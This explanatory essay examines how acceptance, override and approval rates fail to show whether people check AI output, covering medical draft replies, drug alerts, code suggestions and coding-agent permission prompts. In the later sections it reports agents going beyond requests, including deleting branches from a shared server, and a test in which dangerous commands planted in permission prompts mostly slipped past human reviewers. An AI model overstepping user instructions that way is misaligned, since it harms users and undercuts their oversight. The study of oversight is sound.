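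**Time before accepting** is more informative when it is very short, since nobody can properly read a 200-word draft in three seconds. A long delay may mean careful reading or an interruption such as a phone call. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who got only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, and people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds, with no significant difference in accuracy. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of their scores, because someone who sends the AI's work unread will always be fastest.

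People often reverse an accepted suggestion because they found a mistake. A fall in reversals could therefore mean that there are fewer mistakes or that fewer people are looking for them.

None of these measures shows what the person would have done without the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that counting how often people agree with an AI can't distinguish reliance from cases where they had reached the same answer themselves. If a doctor has already decided on a repeat blood test and the draft recommends one, accepting the draft involves little reliance.

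Researchers get around this by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of times people switch to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. This fraction still doesn't show whether switching was a good idea.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two measures:

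- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A reviewer with perfect judgment would accept 100% of the AI's correct suggestions and override 100% of its wrong ones. A reviewer who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while one who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%. Using only one measure would make one of these two reviewers look perfect.

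Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

The two figures together suggest that people kept their first answer about 70% of the time whether or not the AI's advice was good. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 71.9% of the time and so switched to its wrong answer 28.1% of the time. They switched to its right answer 29.6% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people switched to right answers 38.9% of the time and to wrong ones 30.6%, so they were a little better at telling good advice from bad.

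Few workplaces can calculate these measures, because a co-pilot normally shows its draft before the person has written anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a research review, found clear gaps in how studies of practical applications measure reliance.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and recorded each team's answer before and after it saw answers from two AI teammates. When a team had no answer or wasn't confident, it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of those cases. A team with no answer of its own has little to lose by taking one that is probably right, so the high adoption rate is not by itself evidence of over-reliance.

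Overall, teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they needed one. But that low average hides a serious weakness, because when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

### Why an acceptance rate rises

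Suppose a hospital's acceptance rate rises from 78% to 84% over six months. The co-pilot may have improved, or the doctors may have learned when to trust it. They may also be using it for easier tasks, or checking its suggestions less. The table shows how each could produce this rise.

| | Error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | False override rate (*f*) | Accepted suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
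| Before the rise | 20% | 70% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Better model | 10% | 70% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Easier tasks | 10% | 70% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Learned trust | 20% | 70% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Complacency | 20% | 51% | 7.3% | 11.7% |

A better model and easier tasks look the same in the overall acceptance and override rates. To separate them, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past messages and have experts grade both. If the model has improved, the new version will make fewer mistakes.

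The hospital can also look at the acceptance rate for each type of message. Suppose doctors accept 95% of paperwork drafts and 61% of medication drafts. If paperwork grows from half of all drafts to two-thirds, the overall acceptance rate rises from 78% to 84% even though the rate for each type stays the same.

Learned trust and complacency are harder to tell apart because both lower the false override rate. A doctor who has learned which drafts are reliable rejects fewer correct ones, and so does a doctor who has stopped reading some of them. Only the catch rate distinguishes the two, which is why it is worth planting errors to measure it. If doctors still catch 70% of the planted errors, the rise in acceptance probably reflects learning. If they catch 51%, they are checking less, and the hospital must decide whether that is still enough given the error rate and the stakes.

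The trivia players are an example of learned trust. Over the tournament, teams became more likely to adopt correct AI answers. When their two AIs disagreed, teams also got better at picking the right answer, from 27% of the time early on to 75% later. Greater deference alone would not explain this improvement. However, teams could choose new AI teammates before each round, so they may have learned partly which AIs to pick and partly which answers to believe.

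Several of these changes can happen at once. Because people tend to check a better model less, the error rate and the catch rate may fall together. Real errors may also become harder to spot after an update while the planted ones stay the same. A hospital that keeps using its old planted errors could then report a steady catch rate while more of the real errors get through.

### When following the AI went with better results

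Rising acceptance can be a good sign, and some of the best evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support workers as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model, and most of the rollout was in late 2020 and early 2021. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced and lower-skilled workers improved in both speed and quality.

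The researchers also measured adherence, the share of suggestions that a worker followed, which averaged 38%. They divided workers into five groups by their adherence in the first month. Productivity rose by about 10% in the group with the lowest adherence and by close to 25% in the group with the highest.

This doesn't prove that following more suggestions caused the larger gains. Workers chose how often to follow the assistant, and those who followed it most may have had the chats that suited it best. The measure also counted a reply as adherence if the worker typed something very similar by hand, so it included some replies the worker would have written anyway.

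Two further findings make learned trust more plausible. Workers who followed few suggestions at first followed more over the next few months, as one would expect if they found the suggestions useful. And when technical faults cut off the assistant, workers who had often followed its suggestions still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. The first group seems to have learned something from the suggestions. Long outages were rare, so the estimates of what happened during them are rough.

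The results for the most skilled workers are a reason for caution. Their adherence rose as quickly as everyone else's, but they gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. They may have been accepting adequate replies instead of writing better ones. The study did not measure how many suggestions were wrong or how many of those the workers caught, so it can't show whether the best workers had become complacent or had decided that a slightly worse reply was worth the effort saved.

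## Drafted messages and drug alerts in medicine

Several hospitals have published figures on how often clinicians use AI-drafted replies and how long the replies take. Few have measured how many drafts were wrong or how many of the wrong ones reached patients.

### From the patient's message to the reply

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of Epic's drafting tool at UC San Diego Health. When a patient wrote about a refill, a test result or paperwork, or asked a general question, a draft usually appeared beside the message within a minute. If the system took more than four minutes, the doctor saw only the message. Otherwise she saw both and clicked "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

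A drafted reply ended with a line telling the patient that the doctor had reviewed and edited it. The software added this line by default, before the doctor had made any edits, so it was not evidence that she had checked the reply.

In one exchange, a patient had lost weight on a drug, and the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose in stock. The AI drafted a reply that offered to prescribe that dose but recommended an appointment first. The doctor kept the greeting, the praise for the weight loss and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand. She replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and that the pharmacy said it could not be split, and asked what the patient thought. Because she changed the advice about the drug, the reply was in substance an override, but she kept so much of the wording that a word count would class it as close to an acceptance.

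### The early American pilots

Tai-Seale and colleagues also ran one of the better-designed early tests, in the summer of 2023. Fifty-two primary care physicians volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose about half to get drafts immediately and the rest to get them three weeks later. They also compared the volunteers with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. They analysed 10,679 replies, whether or not the doctor had used a draft, so the results show the effect of having drafts in the inbox.

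With drafts available, the time from opening a message to starting a reply rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, though that could easily be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer. Before the trial, the volunteers typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds answering it, so the changes amount to roughly 6 more seconds of reading and perhaps 4 fewer of writing.

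Other pilots found low use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, only seven of them in live medical record systems. In one of those seven, staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% after nurses joined, but they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A third pilot, with 162 staff, had an average use rate of 20% and no change in reading or writing time, yet task load and work exhaustion scores fell significantly among staff who answered its survey. A draft may make it less tiring to start a reply even when it saves no time.

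A larger deployment in New York shows how much a use rate depends on what the hospital counts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 staff between October 2023 and August 2024. They used drafts 19.4% of the time, but 80% of all drafts were for messages that nobody answered. If the 19.4% counts only answered messages, as seems likely, staff used about 4% of all drafts.

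Staff may spend time reading drafts they don't use. According to NYU Stern, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch. TechTarget reports that the researchers estimate reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the message alone. If the 24-second difference is a real saving, staff would use about 4 of every 100 drafts and save around 93 seconds in total. They would lose time overall if they spent more than one second on each of the other 96.

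### An override rate from a Dutch hospital

The Dutch hospital with the norovirus patient had a higher use rate. Over 16 weeks in 2024, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues recorded 919 replies from 100 clinicians in 14 specialties. Clinicians started from the draft in 529 (58%) of them, but 302 of those 529 replies matched less than 10% of the draft by the researchers' main measure of shared wording.

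| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median time before starting | Median writing time | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started blank | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Started from the draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster than those who started blank, but they spent longer before they began writing. The difference in total time, 153 seconds against 157, was not statistically significant. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, probably the ones that suited the message, so even this comparison may overstate the drafts' benefit.

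Clinicians overrode 390 of 919 drafts (42%) if only a blank start counts as an override, or 692 (75%) if a near-complete rewrite counts too. The true rate may lie between these figures, because a second measure of shared wording gave the 302 supposed rewrites a median overlap of 58%. The rate also varied by department. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, although every department's drafts came from the same instructions.

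Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues took the pattern of use and editing as a sign that clinicians were using the drafts safely. The override rate alone can't show this, and they did not measure the other three quantities in the override formula: the share of live drafts that were wrong (*e*), the catch rate and the false override rate.

If 10% of the drafts were wrong, clinicians could have reached the lower rejection rate of 42% in two ways. They might have read every draft closely, rejecting 90% of the wrong ones and 37% of the correct ones because of their tone or length. Out of 100 drafts, they would then have started from 58, of which 1 was wrong. Or they might have started from a blank message whenever they felt like typing, rejecting 42% of wrong and correct drafts alike. They would still have started from 58 drafts, but about 6 would have been wrong. Their choices would not have lowered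 the error rate, which would still be 10% among the drafts they used.

The timings suggest that clinicians may not have read every draft they rejected. Those who chose a blank reply began about 19 seconds sooner than those who kept much of the draft, a difference long enough to read a typical draft of about 50 words. They may also have recognised an unsuitable draft from its first line, or been answering simpler messages.

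### Better drafts still need checking

The findings had changed little by 2026. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In live pilots, use was low, clinicians edited nearly everything they sent, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

Some of this may come from weak drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on 51 messages sent to the Mayo Clinic between January and March 2026. Six clinicians, who did not know which system had written each draft, judged that 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of those from two systems that the clinic ran itself. The clinic's systems searched the patient's records, including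 a specialist radiotherapy database, before writing a reply. The researchers left out simple administrative requests, so Epic's drafts might do better in an ordinary inbox.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a much larger set of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that doctors might spend longer editing a draft than writing their own. They estimated this from differences in the text and did not time the doctors.

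Less editing doesn't necessarily save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content, but they reported no significant time savings because they were responsible for the reports and had to verify all of them. The same problem applies to inbox replies. Once a draft needs almost no rewriting, most of the remaining work is checking, so a doctor can save much more time only by checking faster or less.

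A draft that needs little editing can still be dangerous. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026), seven oncologists marked the errors in 50 AI-drafted documents that explained specialists' recommendations to cancer patients. They found a critical error, one that could harm the patient, in 15 of the 50. Yet they generally rated the editing effort as low; a wrong sentence takes only a few seconds to correct once someone has found it.

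The researchers generated half of those documents with an expert's example in the model's instructions and half without. The example improved most automatic measures of quality, including similarity to what experts write. But critical errors appeared in 10 of the 25 documents generated with the example and 5 of the 25 generated without it. With so few documents, that difference could be due to chance, but it is still a warning to hospitals that track how closely drafts resemble the final text. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) calls this kind of measure superficial.

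Experts may not agree on which drafts are wrong, which makes *e* hard to measure. At the Mayo Clinic, the six clinicians had the patients' records and still agreed only modestly on correctness, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more about empathy, at 0.61.

### Do doctors catch the bad drafts?

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how often 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area caught errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the results. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI drafts, which they edited before "sending". Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

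On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each was missed by at least 13 of them, so the average does not come from a single unusually difficult case. Only one physician addressed all four. In the survey, 90% of participants said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

Doctors could catch more or fewer errors in real inboxes than in the simulation. They often know their own patients, so they might notice a wrong detail they would miss in a simulation. Answering a real person may also make them more careful. But 22% of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and doctors may catch a smaller share in practice if errors are rarer and they are busier. The result is still consistent with the diagnostic trial in Pakistan, where flawed advice lowered trained doctors' scores.

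### When the draft changes the doctor's advice

A doctor can also edit a draft carefully and still give different advice from what she would have given alone. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested this with six radiation oncologists in Boston. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote 100 messages from fictional cancer patients, and an oncologist edited them for realism. The six doctors first answered messages from scratch, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages per stage, which produced 156 assessments of the drafts.

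The doctors judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong or unclear about how urgent the patient's problem was. Errors of medical knowledge were less often the cause. A model can therefore do well on medical exams and still draft a reply that advises a patient to wait when she should come in.

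These figures measure the risk before editing, so they don't show how many dangerous drafts a busy doctor would let through. If 7% of drafts were dangerous and doctors caught a third of those, the rate Biro and colleagues found, nearly 5 in every 100 drafts would still be dangerous after review. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different drafts and different kinds of doctor, and a hospital would need its own figures before relying on it.

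The drafts had a larger effect on what the doctors wrote. Replies that doctors wrote from scratch averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited drafts averaged 160. The kinds of advice in the edited drafts were also much closer to those in the original drafts than to those in the replies written from scratch. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and more advice on managing symptoms at home than the replies written from scratch. They less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or a description of what the doctor would do next.

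When two doctors answered the same patient from scratch, their replies had little content in common, with an average agreement score of 0.10. When they edited the same draft, the score rose to 0.52. Chen and colleagues think patients might benefit from more consistent and informative replies, but they also suspect automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. The doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of just using its wording to express their own, as intended.

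Both explanations could be true. A doctor may well keep a useful paragraph on managing nausea because it is good advice that she had no time to write. But if the draft underestimates the urgency, the extra agreement means two doctors are more likely to make the same mistake. The doctors were mostly pleased with the drafts, and in 77% of assessments they said the draft made them more efficient.

### Drug alerts turn the roles around

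Doctors check the replies that software drafts, but with drug-safety alerts the software checks the doctor's work. If a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another one the patient takes, for example, a warning interrupts her. She can then change the order or override the alert.

Doctors were overriding these alerts in large numbers long before language models arrived. *JAMIA*, a HealthExec news report on work by McCoy and colleagues, describes high override rates as an obstacle even for well-designed alert systems. These rates can reflect inattention, because dismissing an alert is the easy option and a doctor who has stopped reading alerts overrides all of them. With drafted replies, a high override rate at least rules out automatic acceptance.

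Researchers have to look at each case to tell good overrides from bad ones. In the studies that explain their method, clinicians review the overrides using criteria drawn from guidelines and earlier research. For example, a doctor might override a warning about two drugs that together can damage the kidneys. The reviewer might call this appropriate if the patient has taken both safely for years and the doctor has ordered regular kidney tests, but inappropriate if the second drug is new and nobody has planned any tests.

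Few publications report whether overrides were appropriate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians. Ten reported an override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

Even that figure can mislead, because researchers usually calculate it as a share of all overrides. If 900 of 1,000 alerts are irrelevant and 100 are valid, a doctor who dismisses every alert unread would have 90% of her overrides judged appropriate. A careful colleague who dismisses 855 of the irrelevant alerts and 5 of the valid ones would score 99%. The scores are fairly close, but the first doctor dismissed every valid warning, a false override rate of 100%, while her colleague's rate was 5%.

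The two doctors' override rates are 100% and 86%, and both would alarm a manager who thought doctors should usually follow alerts. The careful doctor's rate is high mainly because the alerts are poor. If the hospital removed half of the irrelevant ones, her rate would fall from 86% to 79% even if she read them just as carefully as before.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss them, including the ones that matter. A doctor who has read dozens of useless alerts may reasonably expect the next to be useless too. Researchers have proposed that the alerts may overload people's attention, dull their response or destroy their trust in the system. In the terms used for co-pilots, the result is under-reliance.

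O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed note in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* that researchers often link poor acceptance of alerts to fatigue. But hardly any researchers have defined fatigue precisely enough to test the link. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined gave a working measure of fatigue, and it only counted alerts.

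The number of alerts is a poor measure of how much they disrupt work, since a hundred notices in the corner of a screen may bother a doctor less than ten that stop her from working. *Special Issue on CDS Failures* describes a case in which measuring this disruption revealed an ineffective alert that the hospital could retire. Total counts can miss such alerts.

Ray and colleagues suggest tracking how often doctors respond appropriately to alerts. A hospital would first measure a baseline, then look for a significant and lasting fall that other causes, such as a seasonal rise in workload, can't explain. This rate comes much closer to measuring vigilance than the override rate does, since it doesn't rise just because doctors dismiss more alerts. Tracking it also takes more work, because someone has to keep judging individual cases, and nobody has yet tested whether the method works. It would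 also miss doctors who were already worn out at baseline.

The remedy for inappropriate overrides depends on their cause. Ray and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, but not the highest override rate overall. If fatigue alone were the cause, doctors would probably have dismissed every type of alert at a similar rate. They may have underestimated how serious the interactions were, or the warnings may have been badly designed. In that case, making the severity clearer could help more than showing fewer warnings, which might also remove some that a patient needed.

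## Code suggestions and permission prompts in software work

Doctors learn to click through drug alerts, and programmers now face a similar stream of prompts to approve AI agents' commands before they run. Software companies have detailed data on these prompts and on the simpler code suggestions that came before them.

### What early acceptance rates measured

GitHub had no direct way to measure whether Copilot made programmers more productive. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) asked users of the free preview how productive they felt and compared 2,047 of their survey responses with matching usage logs. These programmers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. A suggestion counted as accepted if the programmer put it in the file, even if she changed it a moment later.

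Of the measures the researchers tried, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive people said they were. The correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in reported productivity between users (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that the share of suggestions accepted correlated better with how productive programmers felt than did measures of how much accepted code survived. For the average user, 64% of accepted suggestions remained unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. The ten-minute figure did not correlate with how productive people felt. The researchers think this is because a suggestion can help by giving the programmer a starting point, even if she rewrites it.

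This made it reasonable to use the acceptance rate as a rough guide to whether people found Copilot helpful. But people can feel more productive without being so, as the researchers acknowledged, and even a real gain in productivity would not show that the accepted code was correct. A programmer who accepts a faulty line without noticing the fault may still believe the suggestion saved her time.

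Ziegler and colleagues also warned against trying to maximise the acceptance rate, because a company could raise it by splitting each suggestion in half. Suppose Copilot shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27. If it instead showed the first half of each, and the second half only to users who accepted the first, it could show 127 pieces and users could accept 54. The rate would rise from 27% to 43%, but the programmers would end up with the same code.

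Rates from different products are also hard to compare, because products differ in the kinds of suggestion they offer and in how their display filters work. IntelliCode Compose, an older tool, had a rate of 10%.

### What people accept when an agent writes the code

Inline completion requires the programmer to make one decision about one piece of text, while an agent requires several decisions. Asked to fix a fault in a login page, an agent might propose a plan, ask permission to install a package and run some tests, change six files, and then hand over the result. The programmer could approve the plan and every command but discard the code, or she could reject one command, let the agent try another way, and keep everything it wrote. In either case, a single acceptance rate can't show both which steps she approved and whether she kept the code.

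For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 agent sessions from programmers who agreed to share them. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the programmer saved to the project. Programmers were evidently not accepting everything, since they corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it).

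The closest equivalent to an acceptance rate in these logs is the share of the agent's code that made it into the project, which was 59%. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything and 56% where the programmer and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean that the code was better or that users examined it less. An automatic scan for security flaws gives some reason to suspect that users examined it less. Code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.2 times as many flaws per line as code from shared sessions, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

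A programmer who reads only the finished code also misses some of what an agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Permission prompts let the programmer stop such actions before they happen.

### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

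Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The company suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Most commands are safe, which could explain the whole 97%. Careful and careless users could produce the same figure, as with the two teams that each overrode 7% of suggestions.

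The figure for plans shows that users are willing to reject what the agent proposes, but not that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, because plans may deserve rejection more often. A plan covers the whole task, so it gives users more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't written anything yet.

Plans are also easier to judge, according to the comparison of approval designs in *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. File edits usually show what will change and plans come with a description, but most prompts in real products show only a single-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

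Fatigue and time pressure are another possibility. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time available and the possible consequences. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who approves the same kind of command ten times on a busy afternoon may not want the agent to run it unasked next month.

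Many Claude Code users have nevertheless made such choices permanent. By June 2026, about half of those who used it in a terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 97% therefore excludes many of the commands users trusted most, and users who had stopped looking at prompts.

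The approval rate may also be rising. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) put it at 93%. If it is rising, the agent may have improved or its users may have become less careful, as with the hospital's rising acceptance rate.

### The test with one dangerous command

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command planted in a permission prompt. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

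The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic then ran the same commands through the automated check used in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The totals and the number of disagreements that Anthropic reports are enough to calculate how often the testers and the automated check both caught the command and how often both missed it.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
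|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With this many testers, the usual margin of error on the 13.6% is about 2 percentage points either way, so chance is not a serious worry.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, because she would have more time for each one and more reason to expect trouble.

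Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline looks like the effect of a long run of harmless prompts, but part of it could be because testers who approved everything quickly were more likely than careful ones to reach 50 prompts, and so made up more of the later group.

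This result helps interpret the 97% figure. If 1% of real prompts were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, they would reject 1.4 dangerous commands in every 1,000 prompts. Users reject 30 prompts in every 1,000, so more than nine in ten rejections would be of safe commands. On these assumptions, the 3% rejection rate is weak evidence that users are catching dangerous commands.

### How far the test applies to real work

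The testers were not working in their own code or on a real project, so a command that wiped the files would not have hurt them, and some may have assumed this. Their share of the loss in the earlier formula was close to zero. Programmers at work might check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful, and they had less reason to hurry than a programmer with a deadline.

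The planted commands were also unusual because the software swapped them in, so they may have been unrelated to the task. Real mistakes by agents often arise from the task itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code, and it started deleting them from the shared server as well. That is harder to judge, because the user did ask for something to be deleted. An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11% of the planted commands.

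In the March tests, the automated check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic gives no false override rate for the 1,053 testers, so their sensitivity is unknown.

Anthropic makes the product, chose the test and benefits if customers accept the conclusion. Customers are also told in the same article that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pieces of work. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design flaws to explain. But another organisation could have chosen different commands and found a smaller gap.

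Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped, a person had usually approved the action explicitly. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. Willison also notes that the automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

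People can do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. The players were volunteers who knew the game was about spotting threats, and the commands differed from Anthropic's, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from threats being common.

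The players' vigilance also led to false overrides. 45% of the time, they rejected a harmless command that clears out old build files. Only about one in five players caught every threat while rejecting at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players also had trouble with disguised threats. The most frequently missed one had a familiar name, and 65% of players approved it even though they could see in the log just above the prompt that it would send data to an outside server.

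Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence comes from real work, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the systems had flagged, for example, 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode (0.72 sessions per 1,000 against 0.63).

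### The change of default

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers initially had to select auto mode themselves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions no longer depends on the plan in recent versions.

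If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer for approval. Whether it is wise to remove routine approvals remains in dispute, but the prompts that still reach a person will no longer be a cross-section of the agent's actions, so approval rates from before and after August are not comparable.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

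Many users had stopped approving each action well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, so the drop in manual approval may not reflect growing complacency.

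Suppose an agent needs ten actions to finish a task, and the third would edit the wrong file. A new user approves the first two actions and rejects the third. An experienced user lets the agent run while watching it, and stops it as soon as it opens the wrong file. Both users catch the same mistake at almost the same moment, but the new user's log contains two approvals and a rejection, while the experienced user's contains no approvals and one interruption.

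Watching an agent work can be a more active form of supervision than approving each action. A new user who has to answer ten permission prompts may never consider whether the agent's whole approach makes sense, while an experienced user with fewer prompts to answer can follow the direction of the work.

The example also shows a weakness in the evidence, because if interruptions partly replace rejections, they will rise even if people catch no more mistakes than before. Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each step. People who didn't like the tool would also have given up long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group may have differed from the rest at the start.

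Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step by hand. Experienced users interrupt in 9% of turns, so if they do so for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32).

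These are also averages over many people, so the users who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupted more. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that individuals compensate in this way. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

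Developers in the survey most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent seem to be mainly protecting the quality of the work, which is a good use of their time, but permission prompts are meant to prevent risky actions.

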